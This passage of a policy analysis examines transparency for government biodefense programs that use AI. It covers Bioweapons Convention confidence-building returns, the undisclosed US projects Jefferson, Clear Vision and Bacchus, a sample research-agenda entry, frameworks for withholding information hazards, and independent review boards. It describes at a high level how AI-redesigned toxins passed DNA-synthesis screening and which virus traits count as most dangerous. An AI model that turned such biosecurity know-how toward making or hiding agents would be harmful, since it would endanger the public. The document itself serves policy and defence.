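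The study is better evidence of what officials think than of how accurate the returns are. Shearer and colleagues did not check any returns against the facts, so they cannot say how often governments omit something. About half of their invitations to delegations went unanswered, and 17 of the 23 delegation interviews were with countries that submit regularly. Officials who see no point in CBMs were probably less likely to agree to an interview.

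### The projects missing from the American returns

The best-documented omission is American. For about two decades after the United States ratified the BWC, Tucker writes, its biodefense program was reasonably open. Threat assessment studies were unclassified, and Congress received detailed annual reports on them. In the late 1990s, as officials grew more afraid of terrorism, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies began secret studies without telling Congress. On September 4, 2001, *The New York Times* revealed three of them:

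- **Project Jefferson.** The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had developed, to find out whether the licensed American vaccine worked against it.
- **Project Clear Vision.** Battelle Memorial Institute, working under contract to the CIA, set out to rebuild and test a small Soviet-designed biological bomb.
- **Project Bacchus.** The Defense Threat Reduction Agency set out to build a mock production plant from off-the-shelf equipment, to see whether somebody else could do the same.

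The Bush administration argued that all three projects were legal because their purpose was defensive. Several international lawyers disagreed, especially about Clear Vision, because they read the BWC's ban on delivery equipment as having no exception for defensive work.

None of the projects had appeared in the American CBM returns. In justifying the omission, the administration seemed to imply that CBMs covered only the Defense Department and not the CIA or other agencies, which Tucker called a "gaping loophole." The explanation is also weak, because the form refers to national programs and "other governmental facilities," and the agencies behind Jefferson and Bacchus were both part of the Defense Department. The administration could have made a better case by arguing that governments have to summarize only their "principal" research activities. Jefferson, which involved a gram or less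 of material, might not have qualified. A research agenda limited to "principal" activities would have the same gap.

The omission was especially damaging because the United States had presented its returns as the standard for other countries. Tucker thought that if Iran had secretly run the same projects, the United States would almost certainly have accused it of breaking the treaty.

He proposed that the American returns list even classified projects, without the sensitive details. Where the risk of proliferation justified secrecy, officials would also explain why they had done the experiments and why they could not say more.

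Under this rule, the agenda might have listed Jefferson as a small study of whether the licensed vaccine protected against a modified strain that another country had already made, while the results stayed secret. Russia would have learned little about the strain from that entry, but Russia and any terrorist group that read it would have learned that American officials had doubts about their vaccine. The rule would have helped less with Clear Vision, because its critics objected to the work itself, and a frank entry would have documented what they considered a violation.

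### Which agencies and projects to include

A government publishing an agenda first has to decide whose work to include. UNODA says the defense ministry will almost always be responsible for any biodefense program, but advises officials to also check departments that deal with civil defense, counterterrorism and homeland security. Given the American case, the agenda should also cover intelligence agencies, and it should cover contractors too. The CBM form requires only the share of funds that goes to contractors and a summary of their research, so a company may never appear by name unless biodefense is a large part of its work. For AI, the relevant contractors would include university groups that build biological models and companies paid to test whether a model could help someone design an agent. A company that only rents out servers could reasonably be left out.

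A research agenda also has to define what counts as a project. CBM returns describe programs and sites, and either can contain dozens of separate studies. Listing only projects above a minimum budget would keep the agenda short, but it would work badly for computer-based research, because a cheap study can still look alarming to other countries.

How scientists use the model is a better test than cost for deciding which projects need their own entry. Work that uses a model to propose or rank changes that could make an agent more harmful, or help it get past a countermeasure, should always have one. Officials could group less worrying work, such as outbreak forecasting, under broader headings. Other states would then get the most detail about the work they find most suspicious, though a dishonest government could hide a project under a broad heading. Listing small projects need not be a great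 burden, since Germany has declared workshops costing €5,179.

### How much to say about each project

Each entry in the agenda should give outsiders enough information to judge the purpose of the work and check the government's account against other evidence. In the earlier example, an agenda that 60% of offensive programs could publish lowered a rival's estimate of the chance that the program was offensive only from 20% to 16%. If detailed entries made the agenda harder to fake, so that only 30% of offensive programs could publish a convincing one, the estimate would fall to about 9%.

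If an entry in a published research agenda names a sponsor, a site and a budget, foreign analysts can compare it with spending records, job advertisements and scientific papers, and visitors can ask about it if the government allows visits. Analysts can also check whether the project budgets add up to the program's total. This check works better for laboratories than for computing, because a government could hide the cost of a small modeling study almost anywhere.

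### Who signs, who reads and how often

CBM returns carry the name of a national contact point, who often lacks the authority or experience to confirm that agencies such as the intelligence services have left nothing out. According to the United Nations transcript, in many countries nobody has the legal authority to make other agencies hand over the necessary information. In a survey at a workshop for contact points in late 2024, 42% of the roughly 60 respondents had worked on CBMs for only one or two years.

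The head of each agency could sign for that agency's part of the agenda, and someone with access to every secret program, such as a national security adviser, could sign for the whole. Other governments could then hold a particular person responsible if the list turned out to be false. Even someone with that access might not know about every program. Tucker reports that some classified biodefense work in the Clinton years went ahead without the full knowledge of the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Whoever signs therefore needs the power to search agencies' records.

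By default, only other BWC members can read CBM returns. Belgium and the United States have submitted both a public and a restricted version, and a research agenda could also have two versions. The restricted version would not be secret, because the electronic platform has more than 440 registered users from 126 countries. A government should assume that its rivals' intelligence services will read everything on it. Restriction keeps material from terrorists and the general public, but also from independent researchers, who already do some of the analysis that governments lack the staff for. Several people told Shearer and colleagues that governments may not know their returns are restricted, or may have chosen restriction long ago and never reconsidered it.

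CBM returns are due on April 15 and cover the previous calendar year. A project that starts in January 2026 therefore need not be reported until April 2027, and a computer-based study could easily be finished by then. An agenda should include planned work and be published at least once a year. Some changes should be reported before the next edition, above all a decision to make something in a laboratory that had previously existed only on a computer. Delegations also told Shearer and colleagues that they prepare each return by updating the previous year's. This saves a lot of work, but old text can remain for years, so each agenda entry should show when it was last revised.

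Adding AI to the official form would probably require the agreement of every BWC member, and members have not changed the forms since 2011 and disagree about what to change. At the 2025 meeting, Britain was willing to expand Form A, while Iran opposed a new process for updating the forms. Russia wanted a new section on countries' military biological work abroad. Several people interviewed by Shearer and colleagues considered Russia's proposal politically motivated.

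On August 21, 2026, negotiators agreed on the CBM section of their draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) by Richard Guthrie, who reports on BWC meetings for nongovernmental groups. The rest of the report still has gaps. UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) schedules the negotiators' last session for December 7 to 11, 2026, and any new forms would come later. But a government that wants to publish an AI agenda can attach it to its next return. Russia says it already volunteers more information than the forms require.

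### A sample entry

The following entry is for an invented project that uses AI to predict which variants of a virus will escape a vaccine.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To warn vaccine makers about variants that the licensed vaccine may not stop, so that they can update it in time |
| Sponsor | Health ministry (70%) and defense ministry (30%) |
| Budget | $1.2 million this year, $3.5 million over three years |
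| Site | A named public vaccine institute, with modeling by a named university under contract |
| Type of model | Predicts how well antibodies from vaccinated people will recognize a variant; trained on published data |
| Is any output made in a laboratory? | Yes. Scientists make single viral proteins, which cannot infect anyone. They do not make live virus with the predicted changes |
| Reviewer | A named board that is independent of both ministries; approved in March 2026, next review in March 2027 |
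| Classification status | Unclassified. The institute gives the ranked list of variants to vaccine makers but does not publish it, because the list could help someone defeat the vaccine |
| Last revised | May 2026, when the laboratory work began |

On the current CBM form, this project might appear only as a phrase under prophylaxis, and the university might not appear by name.

The statement of purpose is the least reassuring part of the entry, because an offensive program's entry would include the same statement. The sponsor is slightly better evidence. A health ministry that provides most of the funding presumably wants a vaccine, although a government could route military money through it. The answer about laboratory work is much more informative, since other states can learn from it whether the dangerous variants exist only on a computer. If that answer were false, a staff member or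 visiting scientist might be able to expose it. The reviewer's name gives foreign officials somebody outside the two ministries to question. The classification line follows Tucker's rule, because it states that something is missing and why.

If the answer on the laboratory line had instead been that scientists were making live virus with the predicted changes, foreign governments would have good reason to be alarmed. Officials who knew they would have to publish that answer might think harder about whether they needed the live virus.

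### How an agenda can fail

If a government leaves a project out of its published agenda and nobody finds out, the agenda gives other states false reassurance. If somebody discovers the omission, foreign governments may suspect even a harmless project and will wonder what else is missing. The danger is greater if the government promised a complete list rather than a summary. Some omissions will be honest mistakes. Shearer and colleagues found that countries differ over what qualifies as biodefense and that key terms change meaning in translation. A government can limit the damage by publishing its criteria for including projects and by correcting mistakes before others discover them.

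An entry can also be accurate but too vague to be useful. "Computational studies in support of medical countermeasures" would accurately describe the sample project, but also many others. Officials have ordinary reasons to write like this, including caution, lack of time and legal advice. Stiefel and colleagues suggest replacing some of the open text on CBM forms with checkboxes, mainly to save work. In an agenda, fixed questions would also prevent vague answers, because an official who had to say yes or no to whether a model proposed changes to a pathogen would have to lie to hide the work.

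Even a good agenda achieves little if nobody reads it. In the 2024 survey, 29% of the contact points who answered never looked at other countries' returns, 30% hardly ever did, and only 7% looked regularly. Contact points are mostly responsible for compiling returns, so intelligence analysts may read them more often. But Shearer and colleagues found little sign of analysis. The UN unit that collects the returns can report only on participation, because it lacks the staff and the mandate to analyze them. One interviewee recalled an estimate that translating all the returns by hand would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the BWC's annual budget.

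Machine translation has made this cheaper, at least for public returns. Stiefel and colleagues propose that the UN unit analyze the returns and publish an annual report, or that governments make their returns public so that others can analyze them. There is also no regular procedure for asking a government what an entry means, although 77% of those surveyed saw value in discussing returns together. A government that publishes an agenda could solve part of this problem on its own by naming an official to answer questions about it.

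CBW Events and several of the experts interviewed by Shearer and colleagues have warned that more detailed forms might discourage countries from submitting anything. This is a serious objection to adding work for every BWC member, but a much weaker one to adding questions about AI to the biodefense section. Only countries with biodefense programs would have to answer those questions, and their governments can generally handle the extra work.

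Publication can also backfire, as it did for the Chinese military scientists whose papers the State Department cited. A hostile government could use a long list of AI projects on dangerous pathogens to make accusations of its own, quoting the alarming titles and ignoring the purposes listed beside them. Other governments could at least compare the accusations with the full entries.

Finally, a research agenda can reveal what a government fears. An entry is most revealing when it links a particular agent to a particular vaccine or drug that officials think may fail. Naming the agents alone rarely causes a problem. Germany listed the groups of bacteria and viruses that its Munich institute studied, and an attacker could have guessed most of them. A reader who compares several years' editions may learn more than from any single entry. If a small study of one vaccine receives ten times the money,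 or becomes classified soon after its first tests, the reader may guess that the scientists found a weakness. Officials therefore need to compare each new edition with the old ones, as well as have rules for what to leave out of an entry.

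## Holding back dangerous details without hiding the program

A government can tell other states about a biodefense project without releasing everything the project found. It can decide separately whether to disclose the project's existence, purpose, methods, results, and the biological data or AI model it produces. The sample agenda entry for the vaccine project, for example, withheld one list and disclosed the rest.

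Details are usually held back because they are information hazards. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, define an information hazard as a risk that true information will cause harm, or help somebody cause it, if it spreads. They wrote the framework to help RAND, the US research institute where they work, decide which of its own biosecurity findings to publish.

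### Five separate decisions

| Item | How it reassures other states | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Shows that the government is not hiding the project, and lets outsiders compare it with budgets and staffing | Usually little, unless the title links an agent to a countermeasure |
| Purpose | Helps only if it is specific enough to check | Which countermeasures officials have doubts about |
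| Methods | Let foreign experts judge whether the work fits its stated purpose | Little in outline, but full details could work as instructions |
| Results | Can show that the government used what it learned to improve its defenses | Which defenses fail |
| Data or model | Add little to what the methods already show | Something an attacker could use on other problems, and that nobody can recall |

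Disclosing that a project exists protects a government from the kind of damage the United States suffered in 2001, when a newspaper found three projects that were missing from the American returns. A statement of purpose is more useful if it names who will receive the results, because foreign officials can then ask that company or agency whether it received them.

Another state mostly needs an outline of the methods. The government can say that a team used a model to predict how well a drug would work, and that the team made no live agent. Releasing the code and laboratory protocols would let foreign experts check more, but it would also let an attacker repeat the work.

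Results are the hardest details to make decisions about, but waiting until a weakness is fixed can make them safer to release. Suppose a government reports that a vaccine failed against a certain variant and that the manufacturer has since changed the vaccine. The report is good evidence of a defensive purpose, and the weakness no longer exists. If the government reports the failure before the vaccine is changed, attackers learn which variant to use.

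Publishing only the good results can reveal the bad ones. If a laboratory announces that it is testing ten vaccines and then publishes eight successes, anyone can guess that the other two failed. To avoid this, officials have to decide what to withhold for a whole class of projects before they know the results, and then withhold the successes too. The drawback is that news that a vaccine works might discourage an attacker.

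### Repairing DNA screening before publishing

The Microsoft-led study of DNA screening that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense cited shows how researchers can make these decisions separately. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous, such as the gene for a toxin. In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleagues found that nearly all their redesigned versions of one toxin passed the checks. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports that Horvitz took a paper on the work to a workshop that October. The official then in charge of biosecurity at the US National Security Council advised him not to distribute it.

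Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, written by Horvitz, describes how the researchers borrowed a practice from cybersecurity, where people who find a serious flaw often keep it confidential until it is fixed. They worked privately for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organizations and policymakers to test and improve the software. They went public only after companies had widely adopted the fixes. A preprint followed in December 2024, and *Science* published the study on October 2, 2025.

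The preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) reports that the repaired screening programs detected an average of 97% of the redesigned proteins that were more likely to work. The researchers estimated by computer which ones those were. They made none of the redesigned proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (July 2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues found that the repaired programs largely held up, but warned that better design tools could defeat them.

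According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because its description was too vague for other scientists to reproduce the work. The solution was managed access, the release of sensitive material only to vetted users under stated conditions. The nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) holds the sensitive data and code, sorted into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and an expert committee reviews each request. Approved users sign agreements that include a confidentiality requirement. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. The arrangement also provides for releasing material once the risk has fallen and for another organization to take over if IBBIS closes.

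The public therefore knows that the study exists, why the researchers did it, roughly how they did it and what they found. Most governments say much less about threat characterization. A foreign government would learn little about the researchers' intentions from the missing parts.

A biodefense program would find it harder to do the same. A few companies could update their screening software within months, but a new vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing, so a government might have to stay silent about a weakness for years. That silence would also look more suspicious coming from a defense ministry than from Microsoft.

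### A procedure for withholding a detail

Officials should start by naming the harm they fear specifically enough that someone could disagree. For example, they could write "A group with a working laboratory could use this list to choose a strain that our vaccine does not stop" instead of just "This is sensitive."

The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), a record of an American workshop, includes some evidence that it helps to ask reviewers to be concrete about risks. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that took part in the Microsoft-led study, recalled that reviewers of its draft report disagreed widely. The most cautious could have too much influence, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which makes AI models of proteins, said that his company's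 reviewers had agreed fairly easily, perhaps because the company asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks. These are only two anecdotes, but asking reviewers to be concrete takes almost no effort.

Officials then ask who could use the detail and whether those people already have it. The team described in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* reasoned that anyone with the skill and tools to repeat the experiment within a few hours might as well be told about it. By the same logic, a government gains little by hiding something from a rival that could easily work it out. But a government report can draw attention to a public fact that few people have noticed. If it identifies a sentence in an old thesis that reveals a serious weakness, many more people will read the thesis.

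Atanda and colleagues write that al-Qaeda took methods for its anthrax project from scientific journals. The project never led to an attack, so it is better evidence that terrorists read scientific journals than that doing so enables them to make a weapon.

The next step is to choose the narrowest restriction that would prevent the harm. The RAND framework has four outcomes:

- publish everything
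- publish the results without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive data
- share the results only with selected people who need them
- do not do the research.

Researchers score the likelihood and severity of misuse from 1 to 5, and a grid matches each pair of scores to an outcome. For example, a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 2 means publishing without the methods or sensitive data. Managers also weigh the work's benefits before deciding. Atanda and colleagues warn against relying on the grid for unlikely disasters, because it can give a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance the same score.

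Threat characterization needs a different default from the one in that example, because its results are often more dangerous than an outline of its methods. Officials should consider each of the five items separately, and they can delay a disclosure until someone has fixed the weakness. Sharing a result privately still carries risk. One of RAND's expert advisers warned that it is very hard to control information once the government has it.

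Every restriction also needs a review date. Under the RAND framework, researchers assess the hazards while they write the proposal, again within eight weeks of starting work (or by the midpoint of a short project), and once more before they publish. The forms take about an hour and a half in total the first time. But the last assessment comes at the end of the project, and a result that was dangerous then may be harmless once a better vaccine is available. A government could set a review for one year later, or sooner if the countermeasure changes. If the review doesn't happen on time, a more senior official should make the decision, because releasing the details automatically could expose a weakness that still exists.

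Finally, officials should record why they withheld a detail. Atanda and colleagues suggest that institutions keep a log of their decisions and consider publishing totals or anonymized case summaries. A log makes it easier to treat similar projects alike and to notice when officials have withheld something because it was embarrassing. Whether a ministry may legally classify the detail is a separate question.

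RAND's review board includes outside experts, but RAND's managers decide when to convene it and can overrule it. That may suit a research institute, but foreign officials would have less reason to trust a ministry that reviewed its own secrecy decisions this way.

### Managed access to AI models

A government that withholds a model from the public can still let some people use it. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) sort tools into four risk levels and recommend open release only for the lowest. They base their advice on six case studies, interviews with 15 other experts and a workshop.

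Developers can separately release a model's code, the data used to train it, and its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. The code alone may be enough for other scientists to judge whether a method is new. With the data as well, anyone who has enough computing power can rebuild the model. Releasing the code and the weights gives people the finished model. If a developer makes all three public, capable users can remove any built-in safeguards, and nobody can undo the release.

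Developers can instead keep the model on their own computers and let users send it questions over the internet. They can then log the questions, refuse some and follow up on unusual patterns. Because this is safer than giving out full copies, Carter and Butchello would make this kind of access easier to get. At the highest risk level, verified users with a good reason could send questions, but only verified users whose specific project requires a full copy would receive one.

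The system would be expensive to run. An unnamed organization with material similar to that from the Microsoft-led study told Carter and Butchello that it expected to spend staff time checking every user and might also have to pay lawyers. Checks also tend to favor people at rich, established institutions. Some interviewees doubted that foreign scientists would use a platform run by the US government, and one said that some scientists might not identify themselves for fear of intimidation or losing funding.

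The people a government most needs to reassure about its biodefense program include a rival's military scientists, who are among the least likely to pass its vetting. The government could let them query a model under supervision without giving them a copy. They would usefully learn what the model can do, but not what its owners intend to use it for. They might also refuse, because their queries would reveal to the government what worries them.

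### Restricting a narrow class of pathogen data

Managed access to a model protects little if somebody can build a similar one from public data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) proposes controls on the data themselves. It defines five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) based on what an AI model could learn from the data.

| Level | Data | Main control |
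|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None, apart from optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accreditation of each user's identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility or resistance to countermeasures, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
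| BDL-4 | Variants more dangerous than known natural ones, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would have to work inside a trusted research environment. They would bring their software to the data and could take out only results that had passed a check. Health researchers in Britain and the United States already use such environments for patient records, though not for training large AI models.

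The evidence for the proposal comes from models whose developers deliberately left out virus data. EvolutionaryScale trained a protein model called ESM3 without viral proteins, and it did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. A genome model with similar omissions also did worse, but it improved when some of the researchers behind the proposal later gave it the kind of data it had missed. This suggests that the data matter, but also that leaving them out achieves little if other people can put them back. Sofroniew acknowledged that the omission also made ESM3 less useful to scientists working on vaccines.

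Bloomfield and colleagues call this evidence early. Their upper levels are based on the assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements of how a virus behaves before it can predict the most dangerous traits. But some models already make predictions about viruses from genetic sequences alone, and if that approach improves enough, the levels will need revision. Jaime Yassif of NTI thinks it is an open question how broad the restrictions would have to be to stop malicious users.

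The rules would apply only to new data. Nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. The article also says that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues say only that the researchers endorsed controls on data in general, so the five levels may have less support than the figure suggests.

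A new, independent US board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would have guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because sharing it quickly can save lives. It is less clear what should happen early on, when nobody yet knows whether an outbreak will be significant. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, a March 2026 blog post, raises this question about the proposed levels. A workable rule would probably have to favor openness until officials knew more.

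Threat characterization is one of the activities most likely to produce data at the top two levels. Withholding such data would look much less suspicious if a defense laboratory did so under a published rule that applied to every university and company than if a minister decided case by case. A foreign government would probably need to have adopted similar rules itself to find this fully convincing.

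### Harmless items that add up

A government could follow the procedure for every detail and still reveal a weakness, because readers can compare editions of its research agenda with each other and with other public documents. If funding for a study of one vaccine triples and the health ministry then asks companies to bid to supply a replacement, readers may guess that the vaccine has failed a test. The government might be legally required to publish the request for bids.

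A careful analyst could always make that connection, but finding it took a lot of reading. A set of 200 documents contains 19,900 possible pairs, and checking them all at ten minutes each would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work. In practice, analysts have had to guess which documents to compare, and many were in languages they could not read. AI models can now read and translate large collections cheaply and look for connections nobody thought to check.

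There is little direct evidence on how much this helps an attacker. Large intelligence services already employ people to do such work, so the gain is probably greatest for small groups without analysts. A model may also find connections that don't exist. Some vaccines lose their funding because a minister dislikes the manufacturer, and an attacker who guesses a different reason and plans around it wastes a lot of effort.

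The closest safeguard in the pathogen-data proposal is monitoring for users who request unusual combinations of datasets, which works only for data that somebody controls. For public documents, officials could test a draft agenda before releasing it by giving an AI model the draft and everything already published, then asking which defenses seem weak. They would need a secure system, because a correct answer would be as sensitive as the original finding. Even if the model found no weakness, a better model might infer one from the same documents a year later, when they would still be public.

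If the test finds a problem, the best remedy is usually to make one item less specific. In the vaccine example, the agenda could report total funding for a group of vaccine studies instead of the funding for each study. This makes it harder for foreign analysts to check the budget, so officials should do it only where the test has found a problem.

### Whether withholding brings the suspicion back

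Critics can argue that a partly open program is worse than a closed one, because a government that announces it is withholding something gives other states a reason to worry. They are partly right, but the harm from the announcement depends on whether offensive programs withhold more than defensive ones.

In the earlier example of 100 similar countries, 20 have offensive programs and 80 have defensive ones. If each government decides for itself whether to withhold its results, and 60% of those with offensive programs and 30% of those with defensive ones do so, then 12 offensive programs and 24 defensive ones withhold results. A rival that sees a government withhold results should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that the program is offensive from 20% to 33%. If a common rule instead required all the governments to withhold that kind of result, and all of them obeyed, withholding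 would reveal nothing about whether a program was offensive, and the estimate would stay at 20%.

A common rule therefore prevents the harm described in the objection, but it does not reassure anyone, and it gives offensive programs a respectable excuse for secrecy. Reassurance has to come from what the government still discloses, or from someone outside the government who has seen what it withholds.

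How a government withholds details also matters. Anyone can find out what kind of material is missing from the Microsoft-led study, who holds it and how to apply for it. A ministry could publish similar information about its own restrictions, including how many items it has withheld, what type of harm each might cause and when it will review them. This information would expose very little, as long as it did not show which countermeasure each item concerned.

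Other states could then check whether the ministry releases results on the review dates. If it regularly releases old results after manufacturers have improved the vaccines, its reasons for withholding newer ones become more believable. If it releases nothing for years, foreign officials would be right to suspect that the reviews are not real.

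## Setting up independent review of threat characterization

A government that withholds its most dangerous results can still show them to independent reviewers, who then report whether the work is defensive. In the earlier example, a passed review lowered a rival's estimate that the program is offensive from 20% to about 3%, because only one offensive program in ten could pass. If seven in ten could pass because the reviewers were too trusting, the estimate would fall only to 18%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on seemingly routine administrative arrangements, such as who issues the reviewers' security clearances.

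### Whether to make an agent in order to study it

Reviewers can't judge a project without some view of when threat characterization is worth doing. James Petro and Seth Carus defended it in *Biological Threat Characterization Research* (2005), calling it a critical component of national biodefense. (Carus later wrote, with Cross, the history that plays down the danger of an arms race.) A government has to choose which vaccines to buy and which detectors to build, and intelligence reports rarely reveal what an enemy's agent can do. Laboratory measurements can replace some of the guesswork, and there was a lot of it to replace. Okutani's *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (2007) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's first bioterrorism risk assessment, finished in January 2006, described each agent only by its infectious dose and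 death rate.

Tucker opposed making new agents in order to study them. He expected the work to cause suspicion and leaks, and he thought it would teach defenders little. In 2004, al-Qaeda's efforts were crude and limited to standard agents, and no state had ever given terrorists a finished biological weapon. Defenders who tried to anticipate more advanced threats would tend to assume that an enemy would approach the problem as they would, an error known as mirror-imaging.

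Okutani's history gives Tucker some support. In 1942 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reasoned that nobody could prepare a defense without knowing the offense. It had little intelligence, so it judged threats by what seemed scientifically feasible. This approach led Allied analysts to assume that Germany, which had no such program, was ahead of them in developing anthrax weapons. Japan, meanwhile, was dropping plague-infested fleas. By the end of the war the American program had cost over $44 million, or roughly $500 million in 2006 dollars. The wartime work produced one vaccine, against the cattle disease rinderpest, and in that case researchers stockpiled the vaccine before anyone considered studying how an enemy might use the virus.

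But rinderpest was a natural disease that veterinarians already knew, so its vaccine is weak evidence about modified agents. The mistakes of 1942 also came from unchecked theory, which Petro and Carus wanted to correct. After President Nixon ended the offensive program in 1969, the Army continued its medical research for at least two decades without a matching threat assessment program. Critics complained that the research was unfocused and unprepared for new biotechnology.

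AI weakens one of Tucker's arguments and strengthens another. If it gives small groups skills they used to lack, advanced threats are less remote than they were in 2004. But it also produces far more candidates than anyone can test. Suppose a model proposes 500 variants of a virus and a laboratory makes five. Without other information, the chance that an attacker's choice is among the five is 1%. For some projects, but not all, five tests may still be enough to show that a drug fails against a whole family of variants, so someone has to review each project individually.

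Reviewers would start with different presumptions under the two positions. Petro and Carus considered the research legitimate if it stayed within the law, and accepted that keeping it there would probably take "strict administrative guidelines and procedures." Tucker would have refused it by default, with one exception for modified pathogens that another country had already made. Even then, he wanted an interagency review and the president's own authorization. Reviewers applying his rule would have to see the intelligence about the other country. Project Jefferson, which copied a Russian strain, might well have passed.

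Reviewers who hold either view can reasonably ask which decision about a vaccine, drug or detector the result will change, and whether a computer model, a harmless fragment or a milder relative of the agent could answer the question instead. If the sponsors can't name such a decision, even a reviewer who sides with Petro and Carus should be reluctant to approve the project.

### Departments that review themselves

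The US Defense Department's Compliance Review Group checks that the department's biodefense programs are consistent with the BWC. When Tucker described the group in 2004, it answered neither to the National Security Council nor to the State Department, which leads on interpreting arms control treaties. He thought that an agency's own lawyers would come under pressure to find loopholes when its budget was at stake. As an extreme example, he cited a Justice Department memorandum arguing that the president could disregard laws and treaties against torture. When the administration defended the Defense Department's two secret projects as legal in 2001, foreign governments could not examine its reasoning.

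The Department of Homeland Security set up a similar group for the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), the Fort Detrick laboratory whose list of planned tasks had caused alarm. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007) describes a group of senior department officials, including some who oversaw the research, supported by a compliance office separate from the research offices. Together they reviewed every NBACC project before work began and could demand more information before deciding. If the group could not agree, the Secretary of Homeland Security reportedly decided.

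Reviewing everything in advance is a strength that some of the more independent systems lack. The weakness is that the Secretary was responsible both for the laboratory and for ruling on its doubtful projects. Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service wanted the White House or several agencies to do the reviewing, partly to separate legal judgments from budgets.

Tucker's version of that idea was a board under the White House's Homeland Security Advisory Council, with members from the Defense, State, Homeland Security and Health departments, the CIA and other intelligence agencies. It would review all federal threat assessment, including "black" programs, whose existence the government does not admit. The intelligence committees of Congress would receive detailed reports and might hold closed hearings every year. Tucker also wanted confidential channels and legal protection for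 scientists who reported forbidden work.

Everyone on such a board would work for the same president, and Tucker himself warned of collusion. Including the State Department would still help, because its diplomats would have to defend a project abroad if it became public, and they gain nothing from the laboratory's budget.

### Committees with outside members

The best-known American committee of outsiders is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the government announced in 2004. It can only advise, and from the start its remit excluded government research that was "classified at its inception," so it could not see the projects that most needed an independent reviewer. In 2011, it recommended that two teams leave key details out of papers on a bird flu virus they had modified to spread between ferrets. It reversed itself a few months later after seeing revised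 versions. The virus already existed when the board first reviewed the papers, so the board could influence only what the scientists published.

The National Institutes of Health's official page, *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, lists five voting members, although the board's charter allows 25. The charter's estimate is about three meetings a year, but the page lists only 28 between June 2005 and November 2024, and none since. Estimated staff support is a fifth of one person's time. The charter was filed in April 2024 and was due to lapse after two years unless the government renewed it. The board's current assignment is highly relevant because it covers the risks of in silico research and biological AI models, but it is tied to a 2024 policy that the government has since replaced.

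Canada has gone further in letting outsiders into defense laboratories. The government created the Biological and Chemical Defence Review Committee in 1990 on the advice of William Barton, a retired diplomat who had reviewed the military's chemical and biological research. The committee has a handful of members, all scientists from outside the defense department, nominated by bodies such as the Royal Society of Canada and the Canadian Society of Microbiologists. They visit military sites, question the staff and publish an annual report on whether the work is defensive and safe, but they cannot stop a project.

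The Canadian reports have regularly found the program defensive, and most of their recommendations concern safety and management. This clean record is hard to interpret because an honest program would produce it, but part-time visiting reviewers might also report it if officials had hidden something well. The reports are useful to foreign governments because the reviewers are named scientists with reputations outside the ministry, who would be embarrassed if their findings proved false.

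The World Health Organization (WHO) has the only international committee of this kind. Since 1999 its Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research has reviewed work on live smallpox virus, which only two laboratories may hold, one in the United States and one in Russia. The members come from all WHO regions, consider proposals before the work starts, meet about once a year and publish their reports. Formally, they advise the WHO's director-general and cannot force either country to comply, but both have kept submitting projects for more than 25 years. The committee isn't always cautious. In 2004 it supported inserting a marker gene into the virus to speed up drug testing, and after critics objected, the dispute reached the World Health Assembly.

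Smallpox is an unusually easy case because the disease no longer exists in nature, every country wants to keep it that way, and there are just two laboratories to watch. But the committee can review only what it knows about. In 2014, for example, workers cleaning out a storage room on the NIH campus near Washington found vials of smallpox virus that had been there for decades.

### The American policy of July 2026

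The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, is the most ambitious recent attempt at a single reviewer. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that enhances a biological agent in one of seven listed ways and could do serious harm to society. The list includes making an agent resist drugs, weakening the effect of a vaccine and helping an agent spread. If a project only might have such a result, an agency can fund it after an "independent third-party review body" has examined it. (The policy also restricts research abroad.)

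Before a project reaches the review body, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the work might qualify. If so, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the same institution weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan for keeping the work out of the forbidden category. The funding agency sends their assessment and plan to the review body, which should answer within 90 days. As the research training company CITI Program points out in its analysis, the agency then makes its own decision, so the body cannot stop a project.

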